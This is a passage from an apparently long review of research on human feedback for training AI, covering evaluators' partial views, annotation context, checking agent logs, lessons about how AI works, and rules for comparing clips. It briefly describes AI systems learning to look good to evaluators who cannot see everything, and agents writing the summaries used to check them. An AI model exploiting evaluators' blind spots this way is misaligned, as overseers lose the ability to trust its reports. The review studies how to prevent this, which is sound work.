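But the algorithm needs a set of features rich enough to express what evaluators care about, the true strength of each feature in anything the AI might do, and the strength evaluators believe it has in everything they are shown. Mistakes about those beliefs can make the inferred values badly wrong. Suppose the algorithm wrongly assumes that the untaught evaluators have had the camera briefing. It would then calculate that they saw 0.4 less grasping in the fake clip and preferred it anyway, so a grasp must be worth 0.3/(−0.4) = −0.75. Lang and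 colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred values, as long as the correct beliefs would have been enough to determine those values, but confusing taught evaluators with untaught ones is too large an error for that result to help.

Mistaken feedback is also less informative, even when the algorithm models it perfectly. Under the logistic formula, estimating the value of a grasp takes about nine times as many comparisons from the untaught evaluators as from evaluators with a clear view, and about five times as many from the same evaluators after the briefing.

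Lang and colleagues tested belief modelling in four simulated versions of the installation examples, giving the algorithm the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs. Ordinary RLHF found the best behaviour in none of the four. The belief-aware version found it in three, including both NumPy cases, where no change to the evaluator's trust could have helped. The researchers attributed the third success, in a CUDA case, to luck, because the feedback didn't fully determine the evaluator's values.

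Lang and Forré's paper is theoretical, with no experiments on people or language models. They suggest using a large AI model's internal representations as the features, since researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to simple patterns there. To represent the evaluator's beliefs, they suggest either prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator or using an earlier, less capable version of it, which might have blind spots similar to the evaluator's. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal.

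One objection is that developers who know what really happened could just show evaluators. This objection is strong for a simulated robot, because the computer already has data on whether the hand is touching the object. It is weaker for an advanced language model, whose internal representations might contain the relevant facts in a form nobody can yet read. Lang and Forré's method requires that a translation of those representations into human concepts exist, but nobody has to find it. For now, the method is only a research proposal, while improving the evaluator's view is a tested remedy for developers who can do it.

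### How much context helps

Showing evaluators more of what happened may help with partial observability, but it also gives them more to read. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, measured the effect on people judging film recommendations. They took one reply from each of 40 conversations and varied how much of the earlier conversation annotators could see. The 78 annotators were experienced American crowdworkers, and three of them judged each reply in each condition. Some judged whether the reply was relevant to the user's request. Others judged whether it was useful to the user, and they also saw the user's next message.

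| Earlier context shown | Agreement on relevance (kappa) | Agreement on usefulness (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of the conversation | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Whole conversation | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| User's first request or stated preference | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| User's need as described by GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Annotators who saw no earlier context rated more replies as relevant and useful. Siro and colleagues suggest that people judge a reply favourably when they have no evidence against it. A recommendation of a horror film seems fine until you learn that the user asked for a comedy. These annotators resemble the trusting evaluator in the CUDA example. An AI trained on their ratings could learn to make recommendations that sound plausible without considering what the user wanted.

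The most effective context was also among the shortest. A simple program searched the user's first few messages for phrases such as "looking for" and showed annotators the message it found. These annotators agreed with one another more than those who had read everything. For a developer, this method takes far less work than a lesson and is easy to repeat with every item. It suited these conversations especially well because users tended to want the same thing throughout. A single early message would be a poor guide if the user changed their mind later.

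Annotators who saw the whole conversation agreed less about usefulness, but their judgments weren't necessarily worse. Sometimes the reply repeated a film that had already come up, and the user then said they would watch it. Annotators who knew the history had more reason to disagree about whether that reply was useful than those who didn't.

Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the original users, so they could measure annotators' agreement but not their accuracy. They suspect that the user's first request sometimes led annotators to agree on the wrong label for usefulness. With only 40 replies, small differences in kappa may also be due to chance. Context more clearly changed the labels, since usefulness labels given with no earlier context matched those given with the whole conversation only 15% of the time. Humans played the recommender in these conversations, so the study shows more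 about how people judge dialogue than about how they judge the mistakes typical of an AI.

### Judging long agent tasks

A film conversation takes a minute to read, but an AI agent that operates a computer can leave a record too long to read closely. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark for automated judges of such agents, notes that checking one long task may mean finding details scattered across hundreds of screenshots and action logs. Experienced reviewers can do this, but it is expensive. Evaluators may therefore see only part of what the agent did, even when they have the full record.

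In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and writes code. Their first study involved 12 employees of a large technology company, all familiar with AI agents. After a short demonstration and some practice with the system, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in to correct the agent.

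Excluding runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, participants working with the agent got wrong one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log entry of three items in the cart, although the browser showed two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent never scrolled down to the site's appetizer section, although its heading was visible. The study had no untaught group, so it can't show whether the demonstration helped, but it does show that people who know the system and understand the task can still miss visible errors.

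In a second study, the researchers tested three ways of summarising a finished task with another 12 people. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a summary built around the task's requirements. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable; knowing roughly what the agent had done had falsely reassured them about the details.

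The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a final study, again with 12 people, participants using it found errors faster, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the original interface were. The samples are too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Still, a developer who measured only speed and confidence would have judged the new interface a success.

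Other research suggests that people rarely use all the context they have. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews in which 17 software developers said they spot-check their agents' work and rely on rules of thumb. It also summarises a small study in which four engineers paid less attention as a task went on. For such evaluators, a lesson on where errors tend to occur may be more useful than a longer record. For instance, someone checking the aquarium calculation could learn to look first at the ages at which children pay.

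The same paper also raises the problem that agents often write the summaries people use to check them. Lang and colleagues left this out of their analysis by assuming that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the world, not directly on what the AI chooses to report. An evaluator who reads only the agent's account of a task may therefore be worse off than the one reading the installation log. A briefing can tell evaluators to compare the account with the original files or web pages, but they can do so only if the developer provides those sources.

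## Knowing how the AI reaches its outputs

An evaluator who can't check everything an AI did has to choose what to check, and knowing how the AI works might help. For example, someone who knows that a chatbot can compose a citation from memory has more reason to look it up than someone who thinks the chatbot copied it from a library catalogue. Lessons about how an AI works test two premises of the argument for teaching: that teaching can correct people's beliefs without too great a burden (premise 3), and that corrected beliefs lead to better feedback (premise 4). Researchers have good evidence for premise 3, at least for simple systems, but much weaker evidence for premise 4.

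### Mental models

In psychology, a mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, used to predict what it will do. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes functional models, which cover how to use a system, from structural models, which cover how and why it works. With a functional model of a chatbot, you know that a more specific question usually gets a more useful answer. With a structural model, you also know that the chatbot builds its answer piece by piece from patterns in its training text, and that it can get today's news only through a search tool. A functional model is enough while the system works well, but it doesn't let you work out why something went wrong.

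A mental model can contain mistakes, or it can be correct but leave out most of the system. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, borrowed two terms from formal logic to distinguish these faults. Soundness is how accurately an explanation describes the system, and completeness is how much of the system it covers. Both terms also apply to mental models. For example, the belief that a chatbot looks up every answer in a database is unsound, while the belief that it learned from a great deal of text is sound but very incomplete.

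### Fifteen extra minutes

For their 2012 study, Kulesza and colleagues built an internet radio service called AuPair, which chose songs from a library of about 36,000. Listeners started a station by naming an artist. They could then rate songs, complain that one was too mellow, or tell the station to prefer or avoid music matching a word or phrase. The researchers recruited 62 people aged 18 to 35, only one of whom had any background in computer science.

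Everyone got a 15-minute lesson on using AuPair. The researchers randomly chose about half of the participants to spend another 15 minutes learning how it worked. This group learned that AuPair treated artists as similar when people described them in similar words, that it gave more weight to distinctive words than to common ones, and that the words came from sources such as music charts and Facebook pages. They also learned which features AuPair could extract from an audio file, such as tempo. Both groups had the same amount of hands-on practice and then used AuPair at home for five days.

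On the first and last days, participants took a six-question test. Each question described a goal, such as getting more music by artists similar to the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would achieve it best. Participants also said how many of the options they could rule out, which served as a measure of confidence. The researchers scored soundness as

$$\text{soundness} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} c_i k_i$$

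where c is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and k is the confidence, from 1 to 4. Scores could therefore run from −24 to 24. Someone who guessed every answer with the lowest confidence would average −3, and someone who was confidently wrong would do much worse.

The participants who had learned about the mechanism scored significantly higher on both day 1 (p = .004) and day 5 (p < .001). This strongly supports premise 3, because participants were randomly assigned to the extra lesson. The fifteen-minute lesson would add only 5% to the five hours that Christiano and colleagues' evaluators needed for 5,000 comparisons, though a researcher taught it in person, which costs more than a video. Participants who took the lesson didn't report a heavier mental workload afterwards.

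Using AuPair for five days didn't replace the lesson. Neither group's average score changed significantly, but the untaught group's confidence in their understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The taught group's confidence went from 5.6 to 5.3, so by the last day the two groups were about equally confident, although the taught group understood AuPair much better. A developer who relies on experience to correct evaluators' beliefs could find that it only raises their confidence, and one who asks evaluators whether they understand the system could mistake confidence for understanding.

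### Did the lesson improve the feedback?

The evidence for Premise 4 was weaker. Musical taste has no correct answers, so Kulesza and colleagues asked participants how satisfied they were with their playlists and whether adjusting AuPair had been worth the effort. Participants who had learned how AuPair worked weren't significantly more satisfied than the others, and the soundness of a person's mental model didn't predict satisfaction either. This is surprising because the taught group knew more about how to steer AuPair, as measured by a test of which feedback would work best.

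People whose scores improved more between the first and last days were more likely to say that adjusting AuPair had been worth it. The relationship was weak, with improvement accounting for 7% of the variation in people's answers (R² = .07, p = .041). The relationship between improvement and satisfaction fell just short of statistical significance (p = .053).

These results can't show that better understanding caused better feedback. The researchers randomly assigned who got the lesson, but not whose understanding improved while using AuPair at home. Neither group's average score changed significantly, so some people's gains were roughly offset by other people's losses. Some of these changes were probably noise, because changing one fully confident answer from wrong to right raises the score by eight points. Cause and effect may also run the other way, with people who enjoyed adjusting their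 stations paying more attention and learning more.

Kulesza and colleagues argued against this last possibility. In the taught group, people who made more adjustments also improved more (a correlation of .39), while the untaught group showed no such link (.01). They concluded that the benefit came from improving an already sound model. But with only 30 people in one group and 32 in the other, the difference between the correlations could easily be due to chance.

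The study doesn't show that the lesson was useless, either, because people's satisfaction is only a crude measure of how good their feedback was. AuPair's library covered about 5,300 artists, compared with more than 80,000 on the commercial service Pandora, and good feedback couldn't make a station play music that wasn't in the library. One participant praised the system but complained about the selection.

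### What to put in the lesson

Anyone who writes a lesson about an AI has to simplify it by leaving things out or saying things that aren't quite true. In 2013, Kulesza and colleagues used another music recommender to compare these options. The recommender searched the records of 200,000 listeners for 15 people with similar tastes and took artists from their collections. Then 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness, voted on which songs to play.

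The researchers gave 17 people printed explanations to consult while they listened. The most accurate version showed a sample of the real decision trees, while the least accurate replaced all 100 trees with a single rule about one feature. The fullest versions also included a chart of the whole process and all 15 similar listeners. The shortest left out the chart and showed only five similar listeners.

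Most people who got a moderately accurate, moderately full explanation scored near the bottom on understanding, although the researchers had expected that explanation to work best. Three of the four best scores came from people who got the most accurate and fullest explanation. An accurate explanation that wasn't full worked badly, apparently because people concentrated on the complicated decision trees and neglected the sheets that would have put the trees in context. People who got a full but inaccurate explanation showed fairly good understanding but little trust. One of them couldn't see why the explanation mentioned loudness so often, and this group gave the three lowest trust ratings.

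Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness matters more than soundness, and that designers who must simplify should give up some accuracy before they leave parts out. Each version had only four or five participants, so this is more a reasonable hypothesis than a finding. The advice is also hard to apply when teaching evaluators about a language model. A teacher can draw a whole music recommender on one sheet of paper but not a network with billions of parameters, so any lesson about a chatbot will be incomplete.

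One of their observations probably does apply to people evaluating chatbots. Every participant at some point assumed that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though everyone had a sheet listing everything it used. One person read the sheet several times and still asked whether the computer took the lyrics into account. An evaluator could just as easily assume that a chatbot had opened a linked document, and telling them once that it can't open links may not be enough.

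### When evaluators can use what they know

Understanding an AI can improve feedback only if people have a way to express what they understand. AuPair let users type words, so they could benefit from knowing that "Merseybeat", a style of 1960s pop from Liverpool, would steer a station more precisely than "oldies". *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) took this further with a program that looked like an email inbox and sorted messages into folders for hockey and baseball. The program started with ten labelled messages, and 77 people had 30 minutes each to make it as accurate as possible.

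Thirty-seven participants could correct the program only by labelling messages. The other 40 could also add or remove the words it paid attention to and change their importance, and the program showed them the reasons for each prediction as they worked. The experiment therefore tested help from the tool during the task rather than a lesson given beforehand. But unlike the radio study, it measured success objectively, using F1. This score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of messages placed in a folder that belonged there with the share of messages belonging in the folder that the program found.

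| | Labels only | Explanations and word controls |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled per person | 182 | 47 |
| F1 of the program as people left it | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 after retraining with every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |

People who saw explanations trained a better program from far fewer labels, but better understanding may not be the reason. In the labels-only group, the program considered only ten words at a time, which it selected itself. People who saw explanations added an average of 34.5 words of their own. When the researchers removed the ten-word limit and retrained the programs on all the words, the labels-only group's programs performed better, because that group had labelled almost four times as many messages. A developer with plenty of cheap labels might have done better without the explanations.

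The best evidence for premise 4 is that, after the same number of actions, the labels-only group never had the better program, even when the researchers used only the labels and not the changes to words. Kulesza and colleagues inferred that labels from people who had seen the explanations were usually more useful. Participants chose which messages to label, so those people may have been better at picking informative ones. In RLHF the developer normally chooses which answers to compare, so evaluators can't use their knowledge this way.

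The study also found that people with explanations scored 52% higher than the labels-only group on a test of how the program worked. That figure probably overstates what they had learned, because they could use a chart of the program's important words during the test and the labels-only group could not.

### Taking advice and giving feedback

Most other experiments on teaching people about AI are about taking its advice. A participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. Researchers want people to switch when the AI is right and hold firm when it is wrong. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, measure this with two ratios:

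$$\text{good switching} = \frac{\text{times the person switched to the AI's correct answer}}{\text{times the person started out wrong and the AI was right}}$$

$$\text{good resistance} = \frac{\text{times the person kept a correct answer}}{\text{times the person started out right and the AI was wrong}}$$

Deciding whether to take an AI's advice is similar to judging a chatbot's answer, because both require working out whether the AI is right. But a person can score well in these experiments and still give poor feedback. Suppose an AI answers ten yes/no questions and gets eight right. Someone who copies all its answers will be 80% accurate, but as an evaluator they have approved everything, so the developer learns nothing about which answers were wrong. Someone who rejects both wrong answers and three of the right ones is only 70% accurate, but their verdicts help separate good answers from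 bad. Cohen's kappa between the verdicts and the truth is 0.4 for this person, compared with 0 for the person who approved everything.

A lesson that makes people trust a fairly reliable AI can therefore raise their accuracy while making them worse evaluators. To improve their feedback, the lesson needs to make them better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

### Lessons that increase trust

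In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) tested whether information about an AI helps people notice its mistakes. They asked 175 adults to tell apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and to say which of two photographs showed the bigger crowd. For some questions, participants saw an AI's recommendation. For others, they could also watch four videos of 15 to 45 seconds about the AI's design, its training data, its accuracy on similar images, and the numbers behind its current prediction. The videos appeared next to the questions, so they were part lesson, part tool assistance.

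When the AI was wrong on the animal questions, people were right 58% of the time without its recommendation and only 22% of the time with it. In the crowd task, people who had to watch the videos followed the AI 8 percentage points more often than people who saw only its recommendation. People who watched a video agreed with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, so the videos made the AI more persuasive without helping people spot its errors.

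The design was somewhat unfair to the participants. The videos correctly stated that the AI was right on 72% to 93% of similar images, but the researchers had picked questions so that half of its recommendations were wrong. People who trusted the AI because of its reported accuracy were reasoning sensibly. Their trust is harder to justify on questions where the AI was almost undecided between two animals. The last video showed how close the decision was, yet most people followed the recommendation.

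Prior knowledge made some difference. Suresh and colleagues tested everyone's knowledge of mathematics and machine learning beforehand. The 19 people who did well in both resisted wrong recommendations better than most of the others, though they still followed many. On the animal questions where the AI was almost undecided, people with stronger mathematics tended to disagree with it more after watching the video of its prediction, and people with weaker mathematics to agree with it more. Few of these differences were statistically significant, but they suggest that a lesson full of probabilities could backfire with people who aren't used to probabilities. Developers also can't identify those people by asking how much they know, because more people from the group with the least knowledge of machine learning called themselves experts than from either of the better-informed groups.

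### Lessons about the AI's mistakes

Teachers can instead focus on what the AI gets wrong. He et al. report that a short lesson from Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin (2021), on how a model can do worse with unfamiliar kinds of data, reduced people's overreliance on the model for such data. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022), Chiang and Yin cautiously concluded that such lessons, in a suitable form, help some people rely on a model more appropriately. The 2021 result is encouraging because the lesson gave people a reason to doubt the AI in some cases and not in others, which evaluators need.

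A more elaborate lesson failed in *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024). The researchers asked 234 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. An AI advised them and highlighted the words behind its prediction. Between two rounds of ten reviews, 177 participants did a debugging exercise on eight more. They judged whether the AI's advice was right, corrected its highlights, and then found out what they had missed. The other 57 worked through the same eight reviews without feedback.

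The exercise was meant to show people when to trust the AI, but their accuracy fell from 67% before it to 63% after. Good switching fell from 0.38 to 0.30, and good resistance from 0.64 to 0.61. If the exercise had only made people more suspicious, they should have become better at resisting wrong advice. However, a difficult session might have had the same effect even without the exercise. The session took about 51 minutes on average, and the changes did not differ significantly among the four groups, including the one that had no exercise.

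The exercise also made the AI look less accurate than it was. The AI was right in eight of ten reviews in each main round, but in only four of the eight used for debugging, a balance the researchers chose to show its strengths and weaknesses equally. Participants already underestimated the AI before the exercise, thinking it was right only about six times in ten. Good switching fell most sharply, from 0.43 to 0.29, among people who saw the AI's failures first. Dandekar and colleagues recommended showing evaluators representative samples of an AI's behaviour to avoid this problem.

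The 2023 tutorial in *Knowing About Knowing* had a similar imbalance. He and colleagues gave 249 people two rounds of logic puzzles, with advice from an AI that was right two thirds of the time. Between the rounds, about half of them got a tutorial of four puzzles, which showed them the correct answers and explained any mistakes they made. The AI was wrong on two of these puzzles. The tutorial was mainly meant to correct people's opinions of their own ability, because those who overrated themselves tended to ignore good advice.

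It seemed to help people judge their own scores. Among those who had misjudged their first-round score, the average error shrank from 1.67 puzzles out of six to 1.14. But their overall accuracy didn't change significantly. Accuracy rose from 46% to 51% among people who had overestimated themselves, which wasn't a significant improvement, and fell from 73% to 55% among people who had underestimated themselves.

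The second group may have learned how good they were and then become too confident to take advice, as the researchers suggest, but luck could explain much of the result. A round had only six puzzles, so people who guessed well probably scored higher than they expected, and people who guessed badly probably scored lower. In the next round, both groups' luck would be closer to average even without any teaching, and the two groups did finish only four points apart. The study therefore doesn't show that teaching harms modest people, but it also gives little reason to think that this tutorial would improve anyone's feedback.

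### Learning the AI's own rules

People can also learn about a task from how an AI does it. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, used Chicago hotel reviews, half from real guests and half from paid writers who had imagined their stay. A simple classifier told them apart with 86% accuracy. One of its clues to a fake was the word "Chicago", because people who invent a visit tend to name the city instead of particular places. The researchers turned such clues into tutorials, hoping people could learn to spot fakes the way the AI did.

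In one experiment, 480 crowdworkers were randomly assigned to one of five tutorials or to none. The tutorials used written guidelines, ten worked examples, or both. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help. People who had taken a tutorial were right about 60% of the time, better than the untrained group but far below the AI. Only two of the five tutorials were statistically significantly better than no training, and the type of training accounted for just 3% of the variation in scores. Participants thought much more highly of the tutorials than these results justify. About 90% of those who got both guidelines and examples called the tutorial useful, although its advantage over no training wasn't statistically significant.

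Interviews with 16 graduate students suggest why the tutorials did so little. Of the 12 who had studied examples, seven mostly memorised words or matched patterns, and all 12 were confused about why particular words counted as signs of a fake. Students who had studied the guidelines complained that there were too many to remember. In a second experiment, another 480 people all took a tutorial, and accuracy rose to about 70% when the AI coloured the telling words in each review as people read it. Part of the difficulty was therefore remembering and applying the lesson, and help during judging can reduce that difficulty.

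Lai and colleagues also made tutorials from BERT, an early language model that was more accurate (91%) than the simple classifier, but people learned less from these tutorials. If this holds more generally, lessons drawn from an AI's own rules will work worst for the most capable systems, since those rely on patterns that are hard to put into words. Such lessons would also teach evaluators to agree with the AI even when it is wrong. This is useful when the AI's rules are better than the evaluator's own, but it defeats the purpose if the evaluator's job is to catch the AI's errors.

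### Language models

People form more beliefs about chatbots than about spam filters or music recommenders, because chatbots talk. *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction* (Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu, 2025) studied people who used a dialog agent to find information. The users had conflicting ideas about how it worked, and the validity of those ideas affected how successful their conversations were. This supports premise 1, that beliefs about a system shape what people do with it. The researchers also got better results by adapting the agent to users' expectations, without teaching the users anything. That is a sensible way to help customers, but it is less suitable for evaluators because it gives them fewer chances to discover that their expectations are wrong.

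*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends teaching people how AI systems work and where they fail. For instance, many users don't realise that a chatbot's explanation of its answer may not match how it arrived at it. The paper also proposes plain summaries of how well a model can be expected to perform, since few people know how to interpret a score of 85% on a technical benchmark. Both ideas are plausible but untested. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have taught people how a language model works and then measured the quality of their feedback.

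Such an experiment might well find that a general lesson doesn't help. When an evaluator compares two answers from the same chatbot, most facts about how it works apply equally to both. Learning that the chatbot sometimes invents citations lowers the evaluator's trust in both answers without helping them choose, like the vague warning about the camera in the robot hand example. The lesson becomes useful when it leads the evaluator to open the citations and find that one doesn't exist. Knowing that a chatbot's stated reasoning may not be its real reasoning could also help, if it stops evaluators from preferring an answer just because the chatbot explains convincingly how it reached it.

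A fair test would give one group a lesson on how the chatbot produces its answers and another an equally long lesson on the subject of the answers, such as pharmacology for questions about medicines. Both groups would need to judge answers with about the usual rate of errors for the chatbot, and the researchers would have to count both the errors people caught and the good answers they wrongly rejected. Otherwise, a lesson that only made people more suspicious could seem to have improved their judgment.

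## Knowing how the feedback will be interpreted

An algorithm can misinterpret an evaluator's feedback if it is based on a different rule for comparing behaviour from the one the evaluator uses, even when the evaluator knows the task, sees everything the AI did and understands how the AI works. Developers can teach evaluators the algorithm's rule or build an algorithm around the rule evaluators already use. Researchers have tried both, mostly in small simulated worlds.

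### Three rules for comparing clips

Most algorithms assume that people compare partial return, the sum of the rewards in each clip. If r_t is the reward at step t, then

$$\text{partial return} = \sum_t r_t$$

Regret measures how far the AI's decisions fell short of the best available ones. Let V*(s) be the highest total the AI can expect to collect from situation s onward, and let Q*(s, a) be the highest total it can expect if its next action is a. The regret of a clip adds up the differences:

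$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

A clip of perfect decisions has a regret of 0. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also study change in expected return, which counts the rewards in the clip plus any improvement in the AI's prospects:

$$\text{change in expected return} = \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}})$$

For each rule, the logistic formula turns the gap between two clips into a probability, with lower regret counting as better.

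The van in their delivery game loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching the destination. If it starts four moves from the destination, V* at the start is 50 − 4 = 46. On path A, the van makes one move away from the destination to pick up a coin, then moves back. On path B, it makes two moves toward the destination.

| | Path A (coin) | Path B (toward destination) |
|---|---|---|
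| Partial return | −1 + 1 − 1 = −1 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| V* at the end | 46 | 48 |
| Change in expected return | −1 + 46 − 46 = −1 | −2 + 48 − 46 = 0 |
| Regret | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of being preferred, by partial return | 73% | 27% |
| Chance of being preferred, by regret | 27% | 73% |

If evaluators choose by regret, 27% of them pick path A. An algorithm that assumes partial return can fit those votes only by giving the coin a value of log(27/73), about −1, so the AI learns to avoid coins.

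Regret and change in expected return always agree when actions have predictable results, but they can disagree when results depend on chance. Suppose the van can spend one move entering a one-way tunnel that is equally likely to come out one move from the destination or eleven moves away. Entering is a bad decision, because it leaves the van with an average of −1 + (49 + 39)/2 = 43 points instead of 46. Its regret is 3 wherever the van comes out. But if a clip shows the van getting lucky, the change in expected return is −1 + 49 − 46 = +2. An ordinary move toward the destination has a regret and a change of 0. An evaluator comparing the two clips would have a 50% chance of preferring the lucky tunnel if they judged by partial return, 88% if they judged by change in expected return, and 5% if they judged by regret.

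### What people do without a lesson

People seem to lean toward regret even when they have never heard of it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* collected 1,812 choices from 50 people who had been taught the delivery game and its points, but no rule for comparing clips. The cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret formula typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57%, and the partial-return formula about 54%, so neither described people very well.

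The difference mattered more when the researchers trained an AI on the choices. With little data, the regret algorithm produced near-optimal driving more often. With plenty of data, both algorithms did well, but the partial-return algorithm did so only because the researchers had collected a second batch of clips, hand-picked to help it. Without that batch, its driving was worse than that of a van moving at random.

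Partial return requires this help because comparing clips of the same length doesn't reveal a constant added to every reward. If each move were worth one more point, two three-move clips would both gain three points, and people's choices between them wouldn't change. But the best behaviour could change completely. A van that loses a point per move should hurry to its destination, while one that gains a point per move should drive around forever. Comparing a clip that ends early with a longer one reveals the constant, because it adds more points to the longer clip.

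Partial return also can't always show whether a gamble is worth taking. Suppose a van can stay put for 0 points or take a gamble with an equal chance of losing 10 points and winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 points but not if it is 9. With either prize, an evaluator who compares outcomes without error will prefer winning to staying put, and staying put to losing. The researchers proved that unlimited choices made by regret always contain enough information to recover the best behaviour, and that choices made by partial return sometimes don't. An evaluator can therefore learn a rule and follow it perfectly without giving the AI enough information to work out the best behaviour.

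### Teaching people to follow a rule

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of bringing people's choices closer to a rule: showing them the relevant quantities, training them to calculate those quantities, and rewording the question. Every participant first learned the game and its points by playing. The researchers then measured conformity, the share of choices that matched the rule, and separately tested how well a van drove using rewards learned from those choices.

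In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's partial return, labelled as its "score", 43 saw its regret, labelled as "opportunity cost", and 42 saw only the clips. Nobody told the first two groups to use the numbers. The experiment was a proof of concept, because a developer who could display the true rewards wouldn't need to learn them from people.

The training experiment had ten people in each group. The trained groups practised calculating their quantity, with corrections, and then compared six pairs of clips without guidance. After a worked example, they compared six more pairs with feedback. The trainers then told them what to avoid, such as choosing a path because it might score more later, and gave them a last six pairs with feedback. Each person then compared 50 pairs from a map that the practice comparisons hadn't used.

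A third experiment, with nine people per group, changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage regret, which path "reflects better decision-making".

They also ran two follow-ups with ten people per group. In one, people trained on the delivery game then judged a spaceship game with different points. In the other, the van could enter tunnels with random exits, and the researchers compared regret with change in expected return.

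| Method | Target rule | Conformity without it | Conformity with it | Learned rewards compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities shown | Partial return | 49% | 75% | Better |
| Quantities shown | Regret | 56% | 76% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 54% | 76% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 69% | 75% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60% | 86% | Better |
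| Training, then a new game | Regret | 73% | 73% | Better |
| Question reworded | Partial return | 55% | 65% | Better |
| Question reworded | Regret | 70% | 69% | Better |
| Question reworded, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 68% | 69% | Better |
| Question reworded, with tunnels | Regret | 66% | 61% | Mixed |

Showing the quantities had large, statistically significant effects on conformity, but the comparison wasn't entirely fair. A clip ended early in 46% of the partial-return group's pairs and 41% of the regret group's, compared with 21% of the control group's. Those pairs are probably easier to judge, since one van has already reached its destination or hit a sheep. The partial-return algorithm also depends most on those pairs, so they may account for some of the improvement in its rewards.

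In the training experiment, all groups judged the same pairs, which makes the comparison cleaner. Conformity to both rules rose significantly, but the statistical tests treated each choice as independent even though each group's choices came from only ten people. The trained groups also got a different question from the control group. For example, people trained on partial return were asked which path had the highest "score so far". The results therefore show the combined effect of the lesson and a question that reminded people of it.

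Rewording the question raised conformity to partial return by ten percentage points, about half as much as training did, and took no extra time. Christiano and colleagues had already used a version of this method when they told their contractors to judge only the events in the clip. But the effect of rewording can be hard to predict. In the tunnel game, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to judge by change in expected return, but the question moved them significantly toward regret instead.

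The researchers excluded many people from most of these experiments. They removed 19 of 49 participants from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the first rewording experiment for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. The results therefore apply to people who already understood the task, and teaching a preference rule to someone who doesn't may achieve much less.

### Did people learn the rule or the game?

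Each trained group's choices fit the rule it was taught better than any other group's did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use this result to argue that the lesson about regret didn't work just by helping people understand the points. If that were the explanation, one group's choices would have fit both rules best, because better understanding should improve the fit to both.

That rules out the simplest version of the objection, but the regret lesson probably taught people something about the game. Only one of its 11 participants failed the checks, compared with nine of 19 in each of the other groups. People trained on regret also fit the partial-return formula better than the control group did. This may be partly because they learned to calculate the score so far as a step toward calculating regret.

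### Two failures

Training people on partial return made the learned rewards worse, even though it raised conformity by 22 percentage points. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write in their conclusion that all their training led to better rewards, but their results table contradicts this.

The trained evaluators had followed their instructions well, and the researchers instead blame the choice of clips. To imitate ordinary data collection, they had generated most clips from random moves, and only 72 of the 500 pairs included a clip that ended early. Choices made by partial return therefore gave too little information about the constant that determines whether a van should hurry or never arrive. To test this explanation, the researchers added 50 pairs in which one van reached the destination early, and had a computer label them by partial return. The partial-return algorithm then learned better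 rewards from every group's data.

This doesn't fully explain why the trained group's data were worse than the control group's, since both groups had judged the same clips. People's natural tendency to judge by regret may have been compensating for the algorithm's weakness until the lesson removed that tendency. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, studied what happens when an algorithm interprets regret-based choices as if they were based on partial return. If the algorithm can give every move from every square its own score, it learns how far each move falls short of the best one. These scores aren't really rewards, but a van that tries to maximise its total still drives perfectly, because the best move from each square scores 0 and the others score less.

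The misreading becomes harmful if a constant is accidentally added to every score. A move away from the destination should score −2, because it loses a point and leaves the van one move farther away, and a move back should score 0. If every score is 1.5 points too high, going back and forth earns 1 point per round, and the van never delivers anything. Still, Knox and colleagues found that treating the scores as rewards led to different performance from using them correctly in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs.

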